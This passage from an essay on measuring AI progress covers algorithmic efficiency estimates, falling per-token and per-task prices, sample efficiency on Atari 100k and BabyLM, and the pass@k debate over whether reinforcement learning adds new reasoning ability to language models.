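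Two studies from late 2025 used recent models and general benchmarks instead of text prediction. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues put models on a common scale using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that catch-up progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year.

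| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
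| MIRI's team | General benchmarks, recent models | possibly 60 times |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because a model can get much better at benchmark questions without getting much better at predicting text. This can happen, for example, when its developers teach it to reason at length or train it on similar questions. Reasoning also moves some of the computing from training to use, so comparing training compute alone will exaggerate the saving.

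Studies also differ in whether they count better training data as an algorithmic improvement. Gundlach and colleagues report that the creators of one carefully filtered dataset claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency from it, although most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of each other.

A rate of 60-fold a year, if real, mostly measures how quickly followers can copy the leaders, which matters a lot for how fast dangerous abilities spread. It doesn't mean the leaders' own training runs became 60 times more effective.

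### What a given score costs

Prices reflect algorithmic progress along with everything else that makes AI cheaper. In a contest called DAWNBench, entrants tried to train a network to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet for as little money as possible. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold, within a year of the contest's announcement. The arithmetic needed to reach the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold, over a longer period. Cheaper chips, competition between cloud companies and better use of each chip's capacity also lowered the cost.

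Using a finished model is usually priced per token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would last.

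A falling price per token can overstate savings because newer models use more tokens. If a reasoning model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many, its answer costs five times as much. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025.

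Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, also counted the tokens. They used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 13 times a year. In a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 reached a score of 75% for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004, a 725-fold saving. (They date o3 to 31 January 2025, which is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April.)

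The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium until its competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

For comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article about the report on the Portuguese site Pplware. The article also gives the report's caveats that companies may train models specifically for popular tests, and that customers save less than the figures suggest because they don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one comes out.

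Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much lower figure by asking about the whole market. Imagine that a company sells a model for $10 and a year later introduces a much better one, also for $10. If the old model's price stays the same, an index that follows each model separately will show no change, even though customers now get more for their money. Zhu corrects for this with a hedonic regression, a method that statisticians also use for computers:

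log price = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

The effect of the month shows how the price per token changed for a given level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 that price fell by about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Following each model separately gives a fall of only 7%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models entering at similar prices. The decline came in steps, mostly when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano arrived, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

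A 13-fold fall each year is a fall of 92%, far more than 40%. One reason for the gap is that Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. That can't be the full explanation, because the price of the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability in Zhu's data also fell by only 37% and 57% a year. The two studies also cover different periods and mostly different models, and Zhu's main index doesn't account for models that need fewer tokens to do the same job.

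Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a customer wants to know. In one version of the calculation, the price rose from April 2025. In another it rose faster from September 2025, and in a third it fell from March 2026. All three estimates were compatible with no change, and Zhu withdrew an earlier claim about the trend. The main problem was that the number of tokens per task had been measured only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to assume it was the same in earlier months.

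The capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and Zhu found signs that models may have seen the questions from six of them in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated fall in price to around 30% a year, and two of the three versions of that estimate were compatible with no fall. A price index requires a measure of how much better one model is than another, which a correct ranking doesn't provide.

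### Time to train and time to answer

Training can get faster without using less compute or money. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how long a set of machines takes to train a model to a fixed standard. In June 2023, Nvidia and its partners finished a test based on GPT-3 in 10.9 minutes with 3,584 chips. In November, Nvidia did it in 3.9 minutes with 10,752 chips. Training was 2.8 times faster, but the total chip time rose from about 39,000 chip-minutes to about 42,000.

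Training can also become faster without using fewer operations. FlashAttention does this by organising the Transformer's calculations so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so its training-efficiency multiplier is 1, yet developers adopted it widely.

Time is sometimes the cleanest measure of progress. Hernandez and Brown describe a test of commercial programs that solve scheduling and planning problems, all run on the same hardware. The programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years, making them several hundred thousand times faster. The chief executive of a company that sells such programs ran the test, so he had a reason to want an impressive result. But the test cut off each problem after 30,000 seconds, which understated the speedup by making the early programs look faster than they were.

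For a user, the relevant time is the wait for an answer:

time to answer = wait for the first token + number of tokens × time per token

At 100 tokens a second, a short answer of 500 tokens takes about five seconds, and one that follows 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than three minutes. A company can often make tokens cheaper by processing many users' requests together on one chip, but each user then waits longer. MLPerf's tests of finished models therefore set time limits. In one test, 99% of requests must get their first token within 0.45 seconds and the rest at 25 tokens a second or faster.

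Counting operations can miss improvements here too, because memory speed also matters. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6× in a year, while their raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6× (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year, versus 2.6× for compute capacity*, 2026).

### Does cheapness produce ability?

Someone who takes the strict view can accept all these figures and still call the gains engineering, because measures that hold performance fixed can't show a new ability.

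The usual reply is that developers don't keep the savings. Efficiency makes each unit of compute more useful, so companies buy more of it. As the price of tokens fell, people used over 25 times as many in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

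Some of the money goes into larger models. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (2026) reports an Epoch estimate that the cost of training leading language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If algorithms also improved 2.8-fold a year at that scale, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, before counting cheaper chips. Without better algorithms, a company would have to multiply its spending by ten every year to get the same growth, and it would soon run out of money. So if bigger training runs bring new abilities, more efficient algorithms are part of the reason.

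Cheaper tokens also make longer reasoning practical, since a model that thinks for 20,000 tokens before answering is commercially viable only if those tokens cost very little. Models also need training to benefit from the extra length. Epoch AI argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, no matter how much computing they used to answer, largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs.

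Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's time horizons to test whether new abilities simply come from spending more on each task. It counted a success only if the model also stayed under a set fraction of what a person would cost, and found that the horizon grew about as fast as without the limit. Redwood acknowledges that models may be succeeding mainly on the long tasks that happen to be cheap, but the result still suggests that falling costs have kept up with rising ability.

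The argument about experiments is less familiar, but I think it is the strongest. Gundlach and colleagues note that an invention whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. It might even do worse than the old method. Researchers discover its value only if they can afford to try it on a large model, and cheaper computing lets them try more ideas at that size. If the Transformer had been invented when nobody could train a large model, it might have looked like a modest improvement on the LSTM.

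This reply to the strict view shows only that savings can lead to new abilities later, not that a saving is itself a step towards general AI. Some savings are also much more likely than others to lead to new abilities. If a company lowers o3's price by accepting a smaller profit, its customers can do more but its researchers gain nothing. A method for training AlexNet with less computing helps with today's largest models only if it also works at their scale. And cheaper computing can't supply an ability that more computing wouldn't produce. LeCun believes language models have this limit when it comes to the physical world.

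A small model trained on a stronger model's answers is perhaps the hardest case to judge. This training can greatly cut the cost of an existing ability, and on MIRI's figures that kind of catching up may be the fastest progress anyone has measured. But someone has to build the stronger model first, and the small model can help build the next stronger one only indirectly, for instance by writing code for the researchers or by generating training data cheaply enough to allow a larger experiment.

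## Learning from fewer examples

Computing is not the only scarce resource. A hospital may have records of only 40 patients with a rare disease, and a robot can practise folding shirts only as fast as its arm moves. Sample efficiency is how few training examples, or how little experience, a system needs to reach a given performance. To compare two systems, researchers pick a score and divide:

sample-efficiency ratio = examples the old system needs ÷ examples the new system needs

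If an old system needs 10,000 photographs to reach a given score and a new one needs 2,000, the new one is five times as sample-efficient.

The ratio of the numbers of examples two systems need depends on the target score. For example, after n examples, a hypothetical system called Quick scores 70n/(n + 1,000) per cent and another called Steady scores 90n/(n + 3,000) per cent. Quick learns faster at first but never reaches 70 per cent.

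| Score to reach | Examples Quick needs | Examples Steady needs | Steady ÷ Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 750 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| 65% | 13,000 | 7,800 | 0.6 |
| 80% | Never gets there | 24,000 | None |

Quick is twice as efficient as Steady for someone who needs a score of 30%, less efficient for someone who needs 65%, and useless for someone who needs 80%. Comparing scores after a fixed number of examples has the same problem, because the ranking depends on the number chosen. Quick leads by 35% to 22.5% after 1,000 examples, but Steady leads by 80% to 67% after 24,000.

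*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this trade-off in a real program, BBF, which learns to play games by reinforcement learning. BBF judges an action by adding up the rewards over the next few steps and estimating the rest. Adding up more steps makes it learn faster but leaves larger errors in the end, so BBF starts with ten steps and gradually cuts the number to three.

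### Two hours of Atari

AlphaZero played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) that a professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, also learned slowly. The 2015 version trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play. People can learn the same games in minutes, as Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) note in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. They limited programs to 100,000 steps per game. Each step lasts four frames, so the limit is just under two hours of play, roughly the practice time a professional human tester had. Their rule became the Atari 100k benchmark, which uses 26 games.

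Atari games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert each score with a formula that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives for DQN:

(program's score − random player's score) ÷ (human tester's score − random player's score)

A program that plays at random gets 0 and one that matches the tester gets 1. These are the medians across the games:

| Program | Play per game | Median score |
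|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 39 days | 0.96 |
| SimPLe (2019) | 2 hours | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.09 |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 0.92 |

Kaiser and colleagues built SimPLe, and Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero. After two hours of play, EfficientZero had a higher median score than DQN reached with 500 times as much play, but DQN's mean score was higher, at 2.20 against 1.94.

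Whether BBF improved on EfficientZero depends on the measure. BBF has the lower median and beat the tester in 12 games, compared with EfficientZero's 14. Its mean is higher, at 2.25, but a few easy games dominate the mean. BBF scored 12.8 in Breakout and almost 0 in Private Eye. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all the runs. By that measure, BBF leads narrowly, 1.045 to 1.020.

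They also tried BBF on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. Those games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched what DQN achieved with 500 times as much data, so its design doesn't seem to suit only the games its creators had tuned it on. (Elsewhere they equate BBF's two hours with 256 hours of DQN's play, a ratio of about 130. DQN presumably improved slowly late in its training, so a small change in the target score would change the ratio a lot.)

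### How the programs learned faster

SimPLe did most of its learning inside its own imitation of the game. It worked in a loop:

1. It played the real game for 6,400 steps and recorded what happened.
2. It trained a world model on the recordings, so that the model could predict the next picture and any reward from the last four pictures and the chosen action.
3. It practised inside the world model, then returned to the real game with its improved play.

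After 15 rounds, SimPLe had taken 15.2 million imaginary steps, about 150 for every real one. The model builds each prediction on its previous ones, so its mistakes pile up. SimPLe therefore restarted from a real recorded situation about every 50 steps.

EfficientZero also learns a model, but uses it to look ahead before choosing an action. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that needed far more play. First, MuZero's model learned mainly from rewards, each a single number that is often zero, while EfficientZero's model also learns to predict the network's internal description of the next picture, which contains hundreds of numbers. Second, EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on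 which frame the point will be lost. Third, EfficientZero uses its current model to re-estimate how well it would do from each recorded position, because old recordings come from a time when the program played worse.

Another way to learn more from two hours of play is to go over it repeatedly. DQN stored its past experience and learned from random samples of it, and it played much worse without this replay. DQN adjusted its network once for every four steps of play, while BBF makes eight adjustments per step, 32 times as many. This much repetition can make a network fit its earliest experience too closely, so BBF regularly resets the last layers of its network and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored experience and learns from it again.

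BBF also has a much larger network than DQN. But when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged only the network of SR-SPR, the program they started from, its performance collapsed. The larger network helped only when they combined it with stronger resets and other measures against overfitting (learning quirks of the training data instead of general patterns).

The value of learned models is less certain than SimPLe's first results suggested. Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, an improved DQN that they had tuned for a budget of a million steps. On more than half the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to match SimPLe. When other researchers tuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps, each program won 13 of the 26 games. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) describes a comparison in which Rainbow did better with less play and less computing.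 BBF learns to predict its own internal description of future screens, much as EfficientZero does, but it doesn't practise inside a model or plan with one.

Progress on the benchmark since 2023 looks modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the record holder. Two newer programs have lower means than BBF's 2.25, with 1.62 reported in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) and 0.93 in *NASDAQ* (2026). These figures are only loosely comparable, since DreamerV3, an older program, has a mean of 1.12 in one of these two papers and 1.25 in the other.

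In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) improved BBF by training five copies and averaging their estimates. They had enough computing for only two adjustments per step instead of eight. With that setting, the interquartile mean rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but the five copies outscored a single copy in only 15 of the 26 games and took about eight times as much computing. A single network roughly as large as the five copies combined took 14 times as much computing as BBF and scored 0.72.

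Most of these methods need fewer examples because they do more calculation on each one. Measured by compute alone, the five copies would be a large step backwards for a small gain in score. That measure makes sense for Atari, where another hour of play is easy to generate, but not for the robot with the shirts.

### A child's share of words

The gap between people and machines seems even larger in language. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child needs fewer than 100 million words to acquire language, a total that would take almost 14 years to reach at 20,000 words a day. They say large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Meta used even more for Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion word fragments, or about 11 trillion words. That is more than 100,000 times what a child needs.

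These figures aren't sample-efficiency ratios, because the child and the model don't reach the same score. Llama 3.1 can write computer programs and explain tax law, which few 14-year-olds can do, though the child may understand a conversation better. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what a 14-year-old can do.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, avoids this problem by limiting the amount of training text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two aims: to find training methods that need less data, and to build models similar enough to children that experiments on the models might reveal something about how children learn.

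The first contest drew over 30 entries. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This shows that some of that data is unnecessary for the abilities the contest measures. The tests put a lot of weight on grammar, for example by checking whether a model prefers a correct sentence to a slightly altered, incorrect one. A model can learn plenty of grammar from 100 million words, but a dataset of that size contains very little about most subjects.

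In 2025 the BabyLM contest ranked entries separately on language tasks and on how closely they resembled people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in hidden words, with the choice of hidden words adapted as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth contest, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

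BabyLM's models still have some advantages over a child. They can go through the text ten times, and the rules don't limit how much computing they use. But a child can see what people are talking about and ask about it.

### When the text runs out

Companies have a commercial reason to care about learning from limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year web text grows by only 3% while pretraining compute quadruples. They ask how best to train a model when text is fixed and compute is unlimited.

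The experiments used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is close to the amount a child encounters. Repeating the text or enlarging the model, the obvious ways to use more computing power, helped at first, but with enough repetition or size the models overfitted and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages it from memorising. The best setting for the larger models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models were always better, and their loss in predicting text closely followed a formula:

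loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.34 with an unlimited number of models, or to 3.27 if each model overfitted slightly more than would be best on its own. This may work because each model tends to learn one useful pattern in the data, and separately trained models learn different ones.

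"Pre-training under infinite compute" estimated that increasing both the size and the number of models could match the standard method's best result with 5.17 times less text. A single small model trained on the outputs of eight kept 83% of the benefit of combining them, so users wouldn't have to run all eight.

The 5.17 figure compares two unreachable limits, both estimated from curves fitted to fairly small models. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain will persist with more text, but training on trillions of tokens would be far outside the range they tested. If the gain did hold, training Llama 3.1 would take about 20,000 times as much text as a child receives, instead of 100,000 times.

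The same methods worked for Atari and for text. In both cases, training repeatedly on the same data and using larger networks hurt performance until researchers found ways to limit overfitting. Several separate networks also did better than one large one.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats averaging and strong weight decay as one option among several. It compares them with pre-pretraining, which means training a model on artificial data before training it on real language. It also cites an earlier finding that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition fades quickly.

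### Why fast learning might count for more

Many researchers think learning from fewer examples is closer to general intelligence than running a model more cheaply. A general AI would have to handle tasks nobody prepared it for, and such tasks come with few examples. A system that needs 4,000 patients to learn about a disease can't learn about one that only 40 people have, no matter how cheap it is to run. So even the strict view, which counts only new abilities, should give some credit to sample efficiency.

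Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made an influential case for learning from fewer examples in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After weeks of practice, DQN scored less than 10% of the human tester's level. Lake and his colleagues argued that people learn faster because they use what they already know about objects and goals to understand how the game works.

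Programs have since improved a lot at Frostbite. After two hours of play, EfficientZero got only about 5% of the way from random play to the tester's score, but BBF got 54%. Lake and colleagues pointed out that a person who knows the game can immediately pursue a different aim, such as the lowest possible score. BBF would need new training to do that, because it learns which actions bring the most points. It therefore learns far faster than DQN without the flexibility that was supposed to explain why people learn fast.

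Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that AI models were like the first, only more so.

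He granted that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding. He claimed that people are better at learning these skills, which the high scores of 2026 don't refute. He also said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't evaluate them. He co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to pursue a different approach. A few days later he clarified that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

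### Evolution's contribution

One objection is that people start with prior knowledge. Kaiser and colleagues note that a person already knows that balls roll and bullets destroy things. BBF starts with a random network and has to learn that the coloured blobs on the screen are objects.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a game. They redrew a simple game so that people could no longer recognise what was in it, but kept the same rules. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from about two. So a large part of the human advantage in such games comes from knowledge gained outside the game.

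Sutskever accepts part of this objection. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' vision and movement. But he thinks evolution doesn't explain how people learn mathematics and coding, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone. If people still learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they must have a better general way of learning.

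That is a good argument against a specific instinct for coding, but evolution could have supplied more general abilities that coding uses, such as planning and language. The student with 100 hours of practice also had about 18 years of life experience before starting.

Evolution can't have passed on a large store of facts, though. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1's parameters take up about a thousand times as much. People must inherit mostly a way of building a brain that learns well, which is close to what Sutskever says AI lacks. The objection may explain where human sample efficiency came from, but machines still don't have it.

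### Whether pretraining counts

A harder objection is that language models can already learn some things from very few examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., OpenAI, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do a task after being given a handful of examples in its prompt, without any further training. It could also use an invented word in a sensible sentence after being given one definition. But GPT-3 had already trained on 300 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether it learned the word from one example or from one example plus all of that training data.

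Counting only the new examples can overstate what a model has learned from them. If its training text contained thousands of similar problems, five examples in the prompt may just show it which of its existing skills to use. A developer could make a model appear to learn from very few examples by training it beforehand on near-copies of the test.

Counting all of a model's training data is no better, because it treats all of that training as preparation for a single task. This is like saying that a 30-year-old who learned a card game in ten minutes took 30 years to learn it.

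A compromise is to share the pretraining among all the tasks it helps with:

examples per task = pretraining data ÷ number of tasks + new examples

Dividing 15 trillion tokens among a million tasks gives each task a share of 15 million. If the model is useful for an unlimited number of tasks, the share falls to zero and only the new examples count. But nobody has a list of the tasks, so the share can be almost any number.

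The problem largely disappears when researchers compare two methods that start from the same point. Kim and colleagues took an already trained model and continued its training on mathematical text. Their method achieved more with 4 billion tokens than the ordinary one did with all 73 billion, a gain they put at 17.5-fold. Both methods built on the same pretraining, so leaving it out of the comparison is fair. The Atari programs can also be compared fairly with one another, because they all start from random networks, but comparing them with the human tester is unfair.

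If we compare a language model with a person to judge whether researchers have found a way of learning as good as the brain's, we have to count pretraining, and current models look very inefficient. Patel asked whether a person's childhood, or evolution, was the equivalent of pretraining. Sutskever saw some similarity to both, but pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, yet somehow knows what they do know more deeply.

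A general AI must be able to adapt to unfamiliar work. When testing for this ability, a system's earlier training matters less, as does a person's education, but the tasks must be really new. For this reason, ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in games it has never seen, and Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for prior knowledge as well as practice.

Sample-efficiency ratios don't measure how long learning lasts. Current models lack continual learning, so even when a model picks up a truly new task from a few examples in its prompt, it loses what it learned when the session ends. A person who learned the same task could usually still do it days later.

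## Succeeding in fewer attempts

Someone who asks a model to fix a program may get five broken versions before a working one. Even if the model learns nothing from the broken versions, they cost money, and somebody has to notice that they don't work.

The standard measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others, then

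pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@2 of 51%, because it fails twice in a row 49% of the time.

Researchers don't know p and have to estimate it. The obvious method is to make n attempts, count the c successes and put c ÷ n into the formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, warns that this gives too low an answer on average. It uses a different estimate:

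pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Suppose two of five attempts succeed. Three of the ten ways to pick two attempts give two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 70%. The obvious method gives 64%. Researchers calculate the pass@k estimate for each problem and then average over the benchmark.

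The correction matters most when some models get fewer attempts than others. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the StarCoder project generated 200 answers per problem with open models but only 20 with models available only through a company's paid connection (an API). The obvious method's error grows as the number of attempts shrinks, so it would have put the API models at a small disadvantage.

### Two models that swap places

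The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. For example, model A might be able to solve 60% of the problems on a benchmark and succeed on 90% of its attempts at those. Model B might be able to solve 80% of the problems but succeed on only 30% of its attempts at them.

| Attempts allowed | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 24% |
| 2 | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 60% | 53% |
| 4 | 60% | 61% |
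| 10 | 60% | 78% |

A would rank far ahead of B on a leaderboard that allows one attempt. But B can solve a third more problems than A, and would do slightly better than A if each were given four attempts.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Curves like these are central to a dispute about reasoning models. Developers train such models partly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely. This raises the score on a single attempt. The dispute is about whether it also teaches the model to solve new problems or just turns something like B into something like A.

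Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. For mathematics, they started with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a small Llama 3.1 from Meta, all base models, meaning they had only been through pretraining. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

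The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. On AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, one trained model started nearly 30% ahead but lost its lead as attempts increased. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

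In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that it solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These were about as likely as the solutions that the base model most tended to write, though this test covered only two problems.

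They concluded that this kind of training doesn't give models new ways to reason, but training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

The claim that the base model "already" has these solutions needs qualifying, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program typing random word fragments would eventually produce a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number to run. That limit is reasonable but generous, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts and being credited with it.

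### Lucky answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k gives credit for luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can reason badly and still reach the right answer, and each extra attempt gives it another chance to do so. They proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

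People can't read that many solutions, so Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Because the judge was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it could conceivably favor the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some of the solutions themselves. They looked at the hardest school-level problems the base model could solve, those it got right less than 5% of the time. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The same was true in five of six clear cases on AIME, where guessing is a bigger worry, but that sample is too small to settle much.

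Programming should give clearer evidence, because a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues saw the base models catch up with the trained ones, while Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its advantage on a recent set of programming problems.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning, even though nobody checks the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 30% of its attempts, and gets the right answer in 90% of those and, by luck, in 20% of the rest. Its average reward is 0.41. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.9 and those with faulty reasoning average 0.2, so training favours correct reasoning. But if the model never reasons correctly about a problem, every attempt has the same expected reward of 0.2, and training has no correct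 reasoning to favour. The proof therefore explains how correct reasoning becomes more common, but not how it could appear where there was none, which is what Yue and colleagues doubt.

### Longer training and the 2026 studies

Another reply is that the models hadn't been trained for long enough. In 2025, Nvidia researchers working on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of problems, mostly mathematics, and had stopped before the models could explore. They trained a small model for longer on a wider mix of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. Wen and colleagues note that the Nvidia researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

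Several 2026 studies track which problems a model learns to solve and which it stops solving. This seems better than comparing totals, because a falling total doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems it had not solved in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

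The losses seem to come from problems the model could solve only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a simple explanation. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and training allows it eight, all eight will fail 92% of the time. The model may settle on a wrong approach before it finds the right one, and then stop producing the right one at all.

The same scarcity makes it hard for models to learn new things. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring one over another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can get past their base model's limits with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

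*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations rather than counting solved problems. It found that training changed which outputs a model favoured but not how the model represented arithmetic errors, which fits the account by Yue and colleagues.

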